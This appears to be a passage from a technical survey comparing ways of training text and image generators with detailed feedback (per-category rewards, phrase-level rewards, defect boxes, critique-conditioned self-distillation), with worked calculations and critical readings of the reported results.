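Training on preferences made the answers more accurate and complete but less relevant. Fine-Grained RLHF avoided the loss of relevance, though it didn't make answers more relevant than the starting model's. Human raters found a similar pattern on 200 test answers. They judged the fine-grained answers more complete than the preference-trained ones in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. On overall quality, they preferred the fine-grained answers in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained ones in 24.5%, a gap that could be due to chance.

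Location may not explain all of the improvement, because the category labels were also easier to learn. The completeness model chose the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model. Workers took about six minutes per question to give either detailed feedback or an overall preference.

### How the weights change behaviour

Wu and colleagues then changed the relevance weight and kept the other two fixed.

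| Relevance weight | Parts without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

The formula suggests why such a small change affects length so much. Each additional true sentence earns a factual reward of 0.5, which encourages the generator to write more. Leaving aside completeness, a true sentence made of two irrelevant parts has a net reward of −0.3 when the relevance weight is 0.4, −0.1 when it is 0.3, and +0.1 when it is 0.2, so the generator gains from adding such a sentence only at the lowest of these weights.

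When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the generator copied long stretches of the passages, and its average output length on the development questions rose from 102 to 179. Without the factual reward, the share of sentences with no detected factual error fell from 82.5% to 64.0%. When setting a category's weight, developers therefore have to consider how many times an output can earn the reward as well as how important the category is.

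### From a written critique to rewards on phrases

Fine-Grained RLHF depends on a fixed list of categories. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from written critiques instead. GPT-4o reasons about the quality of each output, writes a critique, and quotes the phrases the critique identifies as good or poor. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, learns to produce the same critiques and lists of phrases. Each token in a good phrase gets a reward of +1, each token in a poor phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0. PPO uses these rewards to update the generator.

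The update doesn't use the words of the critique. In one example, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection. The phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", which take up space that the missing point could have used. Training makes those phrases less likely, but the update includes nothing about rejection.

The method still beat PPO trained with a single score per output on all three tasks. The middle column shows results for a version in which GPT-4o marked phrases without reasoning first.

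| Task and measure | PPO with one score | Text2Grad without reasoning | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-L, overlap with a human summary) | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Code (average share solved on four benchmarks) | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| General questions (AlpacaEval) | 32.4% | 28.6% | 34.7% |

The paper's text reports a ROUGE-L gain over PPO of 6.7 points, but its table shows a gain of 2.9. The 6.7-point gain is over another baseline, DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

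On summaries and general questions, the comparison with PPO changes the source of the rewards as well as their location. PPO's single score came from a model trained on existing preference data, while the phrase rewards came from GPT-4o's judgements. The version without reasoning is more informative because it also rewarded specific phrases. It did worse than PPO on two of the three tasks, so phrase rewards helped there only when GPT-4o chose the phrases carefully.

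Further tests on summaries support this. Marking about 70% of all tokens, instead of a few phrases, lowered ROUGE-L to 0.196. Giving nouns and verbs more reward than the other words in a phrase led to 0.237, and giving earlier words more reward led to 0.253. All three scores were below ordinary PPO's 0.262. Human feedback with equal rewards across each phrase reached 0.286, almost as good as GPT-4o's.

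The smaller model often disagreed with GPT-4o about which tokens to penalise. In code, GPT-4o had also marked 84% of the tokens the smaller model penalised as poor, but this fell to 58% in summaries and 46% in answers to general questions. Training still worked despite these errors, and it took only about 10% longer than ordinary PPO.

A developer who already knows where an error must be can skip the critique. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) studies models that call software tools but sometimes fill in the arguments in the wrong language. It multiplies the reward on the argument tokens by 1.5 or 3, which improved GRPO but made PPO unstable. This changes how much the model learns from each token, but the whole output still determines whether the token's probability goes up or down. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on coding agents, describes a similar limit in supervised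 fine-tuning. Lower weights make a model learn less from bad passages but don't push it away from them, so the paper's method adds a loss that treats good and bad passages differently.

### Turning boxes into rewards for an image

For images, Zhang and colleagues use their defect detector in a method called BoxFlow-GRPO. Image generators such as FLUX.1-dev work on a compressed grid in which each position corresponds roughly to a patch of the finished picture. The method starts with an ordinary score for the whole image, then subtracts a penalty at every position inside a detected box:

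penalty = coefficient × group deviation × importance / 100

The group deviation is the standard deviation of the whole-image scores for the same prompt. The coefficient is 0.5 for artifacts and 0.05 for misalignments. If two boxes of the same type overlap, only the more important one counts.

Suppose an image scores 0.70, the group deviation is 0.10, and the detector finds a malformed paw with importance 80. The local reward at the paw is

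0.70 − 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.66.

The next step compares this position across the group of eight images. Suppose four images score 0.70 and four score 0.50, and only one of the images scoring 0.70 has a defect at this position, while the rest have none. The local reward is then 0.66 for the image with the defect, 0.70 for the other three that scored 0.70, and 0.50 for the remaining four. The mean is 0.595 and the standard deviation is about 0.096, so the paw's advantage is (0.66 − 0.595) / 0.096, or about +0.68. At positions where no image has a defect, the same image has an advantage of +1.

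So the update still reinforces the malformed paw, but less than the rest of the picture. Even an artifact of importance 100 lowers the local reward by only half a group deviation, which isn't enough to make the advantage negative in an image that scores well above average. If all eight images have an equally severe defect at the same position, the penalties cancel out.

The table compares this with DenseFlow-GRPO, the training method that accompanies ImageDoctor. DenseFlow-GRPO multiplies the whole image's update at each position by 1 minus the heatmap value there. The example assumes a heatmap value of 0.8 at the paw and 0 elsewhere.

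| Position | Whole-image score | DenseFlow-GRPO | BoxFlow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean area, image scoring 0.70 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Malformed paw, image scoring 0.70 | +1.00 | +0.20 | +0.68 |
| Clean area, image scoring 0.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Malformed paw, image scoring 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.20 | −1.28 |

The heatmap better protects against reinforcing the defect in a good image, but in a poor image it wrongly makes the update discourage the malformed paw less than the clean areas around it. BoxFlow-GRPO moves the advantage in the right direction in both cases.

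The lower coefficient for misalignments compensates for their larger boxes, which cover 9.9 times the area of artifact boxes on average. An extra cat with importance 80 lowers the local reward only from 0.70 to 0.696, but over a much larger part of the picture than a typical artifact does.

### Results on image generators

Zhang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev for 500 steps and compared it with the untrained model on five automatic measures.

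| Measure | Change with BoxFlow-GRPO |
|---|---|
| PickScore (human preference) | +0.3% |
| CLIPScore (match to the prompt) | +0.3% |
| HPSv3 (human preference) | +3.4% |
| DeQA (image quality) | +0.1% |
| Realism (a detector's probability that the image is real) | +8.1% |
| Average | +2.4% |

Training on the whole-image score alone lowered realism by 29.4%, as the pictures drifted towards illustration and anime. Training on ImageDoctor's score lowered it by 4.7%, and DenseFlow-GRPO lowered it by 5.7%.

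The realism measure contributes about two-thirds of the average gain. Without it, the average gain is 1.0%. On a second generator, Qwen-Image, which method does better depends on whether realism is included. Over all five measures, BoxFlow-GRPO gained 1.1% on average, while training on the whole-image score lost 1.2%. Over the four measures other than realism, BoxFlow-GRPO gained 0.7% and training on the whole-image score gained 4.3%. A developer who wants photographs would reasonably choose BoxFlow-GRPO, but the result doesn't show a general improvement in quality.

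The coefficients also need to be chosen carefully. The researchers fixed the artifact coefficient at 0.5 and tried three values for misalignments. Average gains were 0.7% with a coefficient of 0.25, 2.4% with 0.05 and 1.3% with 0.025, and only 0.05 improved all five measures. Box areas were an independent reason to choose 0.05, but the test used the same prompts as the main results, so it doesn't show that 0.05 would also be best on new prompts.

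BoxFlow-GRPO adds both a second evaluator and information about location, and these experiments don't separate their effects. A developer could separate them by subtracting the same penalties from the whole-image score and training on that. If the result were just as good, the boxes' positions would be unnecessary.

### Comparing regions with the same content

*SpatialFlow-GRPO* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. It trained two models that edit images according to written instructions. An instruction may ask for several changes, such as making a skirt red, adding a dog and removing a person from a doorway. One evaluator gave both a score for the whole edit and a score for each region. On a test with two to five changes per image, the editor OmniGen2 scored 6.41 out of 10 before training, 7.52 after training on the whole-image score and 8.11 after training on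 region scores. FLUX.2-klein-4B gained much less, rising from 7.85 to 7.97 with the whole-image score and to 8.04 with region scores.

These gains are better evidence for keeping regions separate because the evaluator was the same. However, the region version also changed how the update weights large and small areas. Yang and colleagues warn that purely local scores can harm composition and naturalness, so their method mixes each region's advantage with the whole image's and gives the region more influence as training proceeds.

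They also compare regions by label, so a dog in one edit is compared with the dog in another, wherever each appears. BoxFlow-GRPO compares fixed positions, which may hold a paw in one image and part of the sofa in the next. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for images that contain writing. Its evaluator scores the wording and the letter shapes of each piece of text separately, then combines the two scores. Training compares the same requested text across all the images for a prompt, so a poster's title is compared only with other versions of that title, and a title missing from an image gets 0.

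Their method also shifts from the whole-image advantage to the regional advantages as the noise decreases, because the position of the text isn't settled in early steps. BoxFlow-GRPO instead applies boxes from the finished image to every step, including steps when no paw existed at that position.

Some methods assign credit to regions without failure labels. *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) measures how sensitive the whole-image reward is to each region and adjusts the advantage accordingly. The sensitivities show which regions affect the reward, but not what is wrong with them.

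### Using the diagnosis to edit the image

BoxFlow-GRPO uses a defect's location, type and importance, but not the written reason. Zhang and colleagues tested the full diagnosis without any training, by giving it to the image editor GPT-Image-1.5 and asking for a corrected picture. Two annotators compared the results on 873 images without knowing which feedback had produced which edit.

| Alternative | Diagnosis better | About the same | Diagnosis worse |
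|---|---|---|---|
| ImageDoctor's heatmaps and text | 11.0% | 85.1% | 3.9% |
| The original prompt only | 10.3% | 86.9% | 2.8% |

In most cases the annotators saw no difference, but when they did, they usually preferred the edit based on the diagnosis. The detector found 37.6% fewer defects after edits based on the diagnosis, compared with 30.7% after edits based on the prompt alone and 25.8% after edits based on heatmaps. Much of the improvement therefore came from giving a strong editor a second attempt. The detector also supplied the diagnoses, so its count may favour edits that fix the defects it tends to detect.

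### Are weighted categories still one score?

At any one position, rewards from different categories are interchangeable. In BoxFlow-GRPO, a misalignment of importance 100 and an artifact of importance 10 both lower the local reward by 0.05 group deviations. They have the same effect on the update at that position, even though the first might be a completely wrong subject and the second a barely visible blemish. In Fine-Grained RLHF, a true but irrelevant sentence with no commas earns +0.2 because its truth compensates for its irrelevance, so the generator may learn to write more like it.

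These methods preserve the location of each error. If two answers each contain one false sentence, the first sentence in one and the last in the other, their totals are the same, so a single score at the end gives both the same advantage. With separate rewards for each part, training lowers the probability of the first sentence in one answer and the last in the other. There is no such benefit for failures of the whole output, such as missing information, because their reward is an ordinary score for one category.

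Adding up the category scores before comparing outputs removes further distinctions. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that ordinary GRPO gives the same advantage to any two outputs in a group with the same weighted total, even if their category scores differ. The weights also may not have the intended effect. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, notes that categories with widely varying rewards can dominate the total. For example, if accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 and formatting scores have one of 0.03, equal weights give accuracy about ten times as much influence.

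*GDPO* (2026) addresses this by normalising each category's scores within the group before adding them up. Suppose two groups each contain two outputs, graded pass/fail on two categories. The worse output in each group passes neither category, while the better output passes one in the first group and both in the second. GRPO with division by the standard deviation gives advantages of ±0.71 in both groups. *GDPO* gives ±0.71 in the first and ±1.41 in the second, before a final scaling step across the batch. GRPO without the division would also distinguish the groups, giving ±0.5 and ±1.

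Normalising each category separately makes the developer's weights more meaningful, but the results are still added together. Within a group, it is equivalent to dividing each weight by that category's standard deviation, so different combinations of faults can still cancel out. It also magnifies small differences. In the example above, formatting would gain as much influence as accuracy, even if most of the variation in formatting scores were evaluator noise.

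### A comparison from robotics

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared rewards with and without failure labels for training robots in *RoboFailAtlas*. They collected 124,354 recordings of robots attempting tasks and labelled part of them with 36 types of failure, such as losing a grip, and 15 unmet conditions. They used these labels to train a reward model that also estimates progress and success. They then trained robot controllers on five simulated tasks and tested each on 100 scenes per task.

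| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 38.0% |
| Success signal from the simulator | 40.8% |
| Learned progress and success | 40.0% |
| Learned progress and success, with failure penalties | 50.6% |

Over a whole attempt, failure types could subtract at most 0.10 from the reward and unmet conditions at most 0.05, while success was worth up to 1. The penalty for a failure type applied once the model had detected the failure at two checks in a row, so a controller could learn from a dropped object before the attempt ended. The penalty for unmet conditions applied only at the end.

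The comparison has only one training run per setting, and two tasks account for about four-fifths of the gain over the simulator's signal. Those two tasks also had the longest training (50 and 100 rounds, compared with 20 for the others), and Zhao and colleagues list these lengths only for the runs with failure penalties. The last two rows of the table also use different reward models, one trained without failure labels and one with them. Running the second model with its penalties switched off would show how much the penalties themselves contribute.

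## Training on written feedback

Rewards for each category and region leave out the evaluator's description of the failure. A language model can take a written critique directly as input, so several methods put it in the generator's prompt during training and use its effect on the output as a training signal. But users don't supply a critique with a new request, so the improvement has to carry over to prompts without one.

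### Requesting a good review

Luo and colleagues call their method a feedback-conditional policy. The generator answers a prompt, and an evaluator comments on the answer. The developer then places the comment in front of the prompt and trains the generator to reproduce the answer, using the ordinary next-token objective. Bad answers are useful too, because the generator learns to associate them with negative comments. After training, the developer gets good answers by putting a comment such as "Correct and clear" in front of each new prompt.

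Bayes' rule explains why this works. The probability of an answer, given a comment, is proportional to

(starting model's probability of the answer) × (probability that the evaluator would write that comment about it).

Suppose the starting model gives a correct, concise answer 10% of the time. The evaluator writes "correct and concise" on 80% of those answers and 5% of the others. Requesting answers that fit that comment raises the share of correct, concise answers to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. If the evaluator wrote the comment on half of the other answers instead of 5%, the share would rise only to 15%.

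Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5-nano as the evaluator. Training on a stored set of answers and comments raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 27.0% to 28.8%, less than the 30.4% they got by fine-tuning on correct answers alone. In a further stage, the generator answered with a positive comment in its prompt, the evaluator wrote a new comment, and training paired the answer with the comment it actually received. This raised accuracy to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% that GRPO reached using scores from the same evaluator. With one update per round instead of four, their method reached only 35.3%.

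The researchers still used scores to select the data, although the paper's title describes learning "without scalar rewards". The first stage used only prompts that had both right and wrong answers, and they used GPT-5-nano's scores to pick out the positive comments.

The comments control the generator's behaviour. On the MATH500 benchmark, accuracy was 68.5% with a positive comment in the prompt and 17.1% with a negative one. A comment mentioning unnecessary code raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7% to 74.3%. But comments praising concise answers made the answers shorter in every round, and training became unstable, so the researchers removed comments about length.

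### Learning from a second attempt

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* uses critiques to get better answers, then trains the generator to give those answers without the critiques. The generator answers a prompt, a judge writes a critique, and the generator tries again with the critique in its context. Rewarding both attempts with GRPO usually improves the second attempt but has little effect on the first, which is the only one most users will see. The paper proposes two ways to improve the first attempt.

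One is self-distillation, which trains the generator to produce its second answer from the original prompt. Each second answer has the weight

advantage = reward of the second answer − mean reward of the first answers.

The choice of baseline can determine whether the generator learns from useful critiques. Suppose one of four first answers is right and, after the critiques, all four second answers are right. Subtracting the mean score of the second answers would give each of them an advantage of 0, so the generator would learn nothing from the critiques. Subtracting the mean score of the first answers would give each second answer an advantage of 0.75.

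Correcting the bias in this update would mean multiplying it by the answer's probability without the critique, divided by its probability with the critique. If each token in a 200-token answer is 5% less likely without the critique, this ratio is about 0.00004. Most answers then have almost no effect on training, and a few with larger ratios dominate. The researchers left the correction out because training was more stable and more accurate without it.

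The other method, feedback modelling, combines reinforcement learning with training the generator to predict the judge's critiques of its answers. The generator can then learn from the whole critique of a failed answer, even when every reward in the group is zero. Predicting critiques probably can't replace the reinforcement learning, though. When Luo and colleagues trained a model only to write critiques, using their evaluator's brief comments, its mathematics accuracy fell to 9.1%.

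The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's first-attempt results, with critiques from the much larger Qwen3-235B. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix puzzles | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
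| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench stories (1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains over GRPO are large on Knights and Knaves and on stories, where the test tasks closely resemble the training tasks, but small in mathematics. On Binary Matrix, GRPO with two attempts did nearly as well as either new method.

To test whether the critiques' content mattered, the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so a second attempt does not explain the whole gain. However, the judge has about 29 times as many parameters as the generator, and its critiques may have supplied parts of the solution as well as naming the error. This test can't separate the two effects. Using critiques from a judge no stronger than the generator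 would better test the effect of diagnosis alone.

### Scoring the first answer again

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), by Hübotter and colleagues, trains the generator without a second answer. The generator answers as usual and receives feedback. The same model then processes its original answer with the feedback in its prompt and computes the probability of each possible next token at every position. Training moves the predictions the generator makes without the feedback towards those it makes with it. The researchers call the model with the feedback the teacher and the model without it the student.

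In their example, the prompt asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the generator writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second argument, so the answer should have been `list(range(1, n))`. With the feedback in its prompt, Qwen3-8B gives much lower probability to the tokens that caused the mistake and hardly changes the probabilities of the others, without needing to see the corrected code.

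Let p be a token's probability without the feedback and q its probability with it. SDPO minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, added up over all positions in the answer:

loss at one position = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

Training holds q fixed, so that the student moves towards the teacher and not the reverse. The gradient of the loss is then the sum of (log(p / q) + 1) × (gradient of p). The "+ 1" contributes nothing, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to 0. Since the gradient of p equals p × (gradient of log p), the step that lowers the loss is

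sum over tokens of p × log(q / p) × (gradient of log p).

This has the same form as a reinforcement learning update, but the advantage is log(q / p) instead of GRPO's reward minus the group mean. The table compares the two advantages on the Python example, using invented probabilities. Assuming one of the four answers in the group was right, GRPO gives this wrong answer an advantage of −0.25.

| Token | p, without feedback | q, with feedback | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
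|---|---|---|---|---|
| "def" at the start | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.25 |
| "+" after n, which the generator wrote | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.25 |
| ")" after n, which it did not write | 0.05 | 0.85 | +2.83 | None |

Unlike GRPO, SDPO does not push the probability of "def" up or down, and it raises the probability of a bracket that the generator never wrote. It can also train the generator when all four answers fail, as long as the feedback changes the generator's predictions.

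### Which feedback helped

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competitive programming problems. Accuracy rose from 27.9% before training to 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

The feedback combined the error output, such as a failed test or a crash message, with a correct solution if the generator had produced one in another attempt at the same problem. A separate experiment tested each part individually.

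| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error output | 39.9% |
| The generator's own correct solution | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 44.5% |

These figures come from the first 60 training steps and the main results come from step 80, so comparing them doesn't show that error output alone is worse than GRPO. The figures do show that error output helped no more than a correct solution. The standard prompt includes the error output only if no attempt in the group has succeeded. If the experiment followed the same rule, using both worked better because it covered more problems, not because the model combined the two.

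Including the original attempt in the teacher's prompt made the teacher more likely to repeat it. Before training, the teacher's answers produced the same error output as the original attempt 30.0% of the time when the prompt included it, compared with 10.1% when it didn't.

The researchers also averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so every token in it received the same value, as in GRPO. Accuracy fell but stayed above GRPO's. Part of the benefit therefore came from judging the whole answer better rather than from locating the error.

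SDPO relies on the generator to interpret the feedback. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small, older model, it did worse than GRPO. On Qwen3-0.6B, it did slightly better than GRPO, and mixing the SDPO and GRPO advantages improved it considerably. The same mixture slightly lowered accuracy on Qwen3-8B.

The teacher also has to change slowly or stay fixed. When it used the student's latest parameters at every step, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a frozen copy of the starting model as the teacher, and 49.3% with a slow-moving average of the student's parameters.

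### The result on new problems

The LiveCodeBench result has a serious flaw. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* that Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems. Training used half of each problem's test cases and the final evaluation used all of them, so the score measured whether programs passed new tests, not whether the generator could solve new problems.

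Adhinarta and colleagues set aside half of the problems and repeated the experiment with three models and four runs each. The table shows the change in accuracy on the unseen problems after 200 steps.

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

On the training problems, SDPO was still ahead of GRPO at step 80, which agrees with the original finding. GRPO overtook SDPO on both Qwen3 models after about 160 steps. SDPO also produced fewer distinct solutions to each training problem, a sign that it was memorising them. The training set had only about 65 problems, which makes memorising easy, but GRPO used the same problems and improved on new ones.

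The pattern was similar in science questions and tool use. Average accuracy in the subject used for training was similar, at 66.1% for SDPO and 67.0% for GRPO. Training on any of the four sciences with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6. Hübotter and colleagues had found less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO, but they had trained on code and tested general skills such as following format instructions. A developer can't assume from either result that a model will keep its other abilities.

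Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each method's update with the direction that would raise reward on unseen problems. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. On Qwen3-8B, the similarity was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. SDPO's updates varied far less from run to run than GRPO's, so averaging over more samples would not correct their direction. These measurements are from the start of training, so they don't show how the directions changed later.

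Another test concerned on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a related method whose teacher receives a reference solution instead of feedback. In one mathematics setting, the teacher reasoned at length and the student answered without its long reasoning mode. Training raised the student's accuracy from 19.3% to 33.1%. Accuracy reached 33.2% when the teacher's prompt contained the solution to a different problem, and 44.6% when it contained no solution. The student gained from copying the teacher's long reasoning, and the reference solution contributed nothing. Developers can run the same check on written feedback by swapping critiques between problems.

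### Information the generator won't have

The teacher's predictions depend on text that the student will not have when it is in use, a problem researchers call information leakage. If the teacher's prompt contains the answer 42, the teacher gives 42 a higher probability early in the working, before any calculation supports it. The student can match that prediction only by memorising that this problem goes with 42.

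Robert and Qader (2026) review self-distillation for mathematics in *One Symptom, Three Levers* and propose that extra information is safe if the student could have worked it out from what it has at test time. A message that a program divided by zero usually meets this criterion, because the generator could have checked for zeros itself. The feedback "Don't include n" doesn't meet it when the prompt asks for "all numbers from 1 to n", because most people would take that to include n and nothing in the prompt suggests otherwise. Training on that feedback would teach the generator to leave n out for every user, including those who want it.

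Robert and Qader also explain how this kind of training can make a model express less doubt. SDPO's advantage, log(q / p), measures how much more likely a token becomes once the extra information is available. A worked solution makes the steps it contains more likely and words such as "wait" and "maybe" less likely, because it leaves little to be unsure about. A student without the solution may need that hesitation to find its mistakes. In one study they review, training with such information lowered the average accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% of its original value.

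Shorter answers are therefore hard to interpret. Hübotter and colleagues count them as an advantage and give a convincing example. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, used "Wait" 25 times and got the answer wrong, while the SDPO model got it right in 764 tokens. Removing circular doubt like this helps, but training may also remove doubt that leads to a useful check.

Over time, the generator may settle on fewer ways to solve a problem, which Robert and Qader call collapse. An average score can hide this. In another study they review, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

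Most of this evidence concerns worked solutions, and critiques may be safer. Robert and Qader describe an experiment in which a critic copied the correct steps of the student's answer word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Training with these critiques beat training with the reference solution by 5.27 points and GRPO by 16.11 points. The critique changed the teacher's predictions only where the reasoning failed, whereas the reference solution changed them at every token, including the correct ones.

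The review covers work up to August 2026 and lists SDPO's 48.8% as evidence that error output is a good kind of feedback. The later test on unseen problems removes most of that support. Robert and Qader also acknowledge that no study has compared all the kinds of information under the same conditions, so their ranking is provisional.

### A failure with search agents

The problem is worse for search agents because the teacher's extra text can include evidence the student hasn't found yet. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The teacher's prompt contained a successful attempt at the same question, including the retrieved passages.

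They tried the plain method and a version that limited the size of each update. In both, the success rate stayed close to zero for much of the 200 training steps, apart from a brief recovery around step 180. Adding the method to GRPO made GRPO worse. The teacher was often better than the student, but the method failed to transfer that advantage.

Yang and colleagues found that the agents had started to repeat the same patterns of reasoning and searching whatever the question, which they call decoding collapse. The outputs looked varied, so the collapse might not show up in the usual measures. The method also needs at least one success in each group to build the teacher's prompt. As the agents got worse, fewer groups had a success, so there was less to learn from.

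A successful attempt can also be a poor example. In one sample prompt, the question is whether Henri Leconte or Jonathan Stark won more Grand Slam tennis titles. The successful attempt consists of one search, which retrieves three passages about Stark and none about Leconte, followed by the answer "Stark". The answer is right, but the student would learn to stop searching before it had the evidence.

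Slowing down the teacher prevented the worst outcome. The table gives average accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4% |
| Self-distillation with a slow-moving teacher | 20.6% |
| Distillation from a separate 7B model | 27.4% |
| GRPO | 34.8% |
| GRPO, then distillation from the 7B model | 28.7% |

Even the stabilised version did much worse than GRPO. Distillation from a larger model also undid some of GRPO's gains, which isn't surprising because the larger model scored only 30.4%. In a separate comparison, putting successful attempts in the larger model's prompt made its training signal less useful. These experiments used no critiques, so they don't show whether a short comment such as "you never searched for Leconte" would have worked better.

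### Proposed repairs

One fix is to follow the teacher less closely where it disagrees with the student. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) multiplies SDPO's advantage by 1 − α, where α grows with the disagreement between the two sets of predictions. A large disagreement suggests that the teacher's prediction depends heavily on the extra information. In the Python example, though, the largest disagreement is at the mistake, so the method would also weaken the correction there. The effect is small because α can't exceed 0.15, so the plus sign's advantage would change from −2.20 to −1.87 at most.

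Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four sciences. Average accuracy was 65.1% with *DemoPSD*, 63.4% with SDPO and 60.5% with GRPO. On GPQA, a harder set of science questions that they did not train on, *DemoPSD* scored 54.4% and SDPO 46.5%. More than half of that gap comes from chemistry, where SDPO's accuracy fell from 40.5% to 28.6% during training. They report no GPQA result for GRPO, so we can't tell from this test whether *DemoPSD* generalises better than training with ordinary rewards. They tried several settings for each science and reported the best. At another setting, *DemoPSD*'s biology score was the same as SDPO's.

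*Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) goes further and reverses the teacher's signal. It starts from GRPO and leaves the update for wrong answers unchanged. In correct answers, it adds weight to tokens that the student gave a higher probability than the teacher did, because the student reached the right result in its own way. These tokens often start a new line of reasoning, as "wait" and "another" do, so the method preserves the hesitation that self-distillation tends to remove.

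This raised Qwen3-8B-Base to 27.9% on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, compared with 19.8% for GRPO. On the easier MATH500, the scores were 84.4% and 83.6%. Kim and colleagues also tested RLSD, an earlier fix in which the reward determines whether a token becomes more or less likely and the teacher determines only by how much. On Qwen3-4B-Base, RLSD did worse than GRPO on all six mathematics benchmarks. SDPO collapsed early in training on the base models.

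Reversing the signal may be a good way to preserve varied reasoning, but the model doesn't learn from a diagnosis. The teacher's prompt contains a correct solution instead of a critique, and the wrong answers, which a critique could help correct, receive only the ordinary GRPO update.

The repairs have succeeded mainly on mathematics and multiple-choice science with small Qwen models. Adhinarta and colleagues did not include them in their test on unseen programming problems. Until someone tests the repairs on such problems, a developer who tries SDPO should use a slow-moving teacher, keep some problems out of training, and run GRPO on the same data for comparison.

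### Editing text instead of weights

Feedback Descent avoids these training problems by working without changing the model's weights. Stanford AI Lab uses it to improve a piece of text, such as a prompt, the code for a drawing or the written formula of a molecule. An evaluator comments on each candidate. A language model then reads a small set of the best candidates so far, along with all the comments, and writes a revision. The candidates can keep improving for up to 1,000 rounds.

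In drug design, the method needed on average 3.8 times fewer runs of the binding simulator than REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method built for molecules. For several target proteins, it found candidates that scored above 99.9% of a database of 260,000 compounds. In drawing, five rounds of comments produced better images than giving the model the judge's full instructions at the start, so the comments helped in ways the criteria alone did not. In prompt optimisation, the method did about as well as GEPA, a leading prompt optimiser, and better than GRPO.

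Feedback Descent does much less for a skill the model lacks. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* compares it with other methods, including the paper's own self-distillation method. On Knights and Knaves, Feedback Descent scored 5.5%, no better than the untrained model's 5.8%, while self-distillation reached 80.2%. On LitBench stories, Feedback Descent scored 8.25, compared with 6.83 for GRPO and 8.80 for self-distillation. But on WritingBench, which includes other kinds of writing, it scored 5.30, below the untrained model's 5.71.

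Feedback Descent is the better choice when the goal is one excellent result, such as a molecule, and each evaluation is expensive. It also suits developers who can't change the model's weights, or whose requirements change often, because they can read an edited prompt and undo it. Training the weights makes more sense when the same failure keeps appearing on new prompts and instructions don't prevent it. For the cat picture, asking for one cat at each end of the sofa might fix the count, but rewording the prompt is unlikely to help if the generator has never learned to draw a paw properly.

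## Choosing new training data from a failure report

If a generator draws malformed paws regardless of the prompt's wording, a developer can train it on more prompts that ask for paws. The failure report then determines the next training prompts, while the reward for each output remains an ordinary number, so this approach works with existing training algorithms. It also avoids the leakage problem of self-distillation, because the diagnosis never appears in the generator's prompt.

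### How APT works

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, automated this process for image generators.

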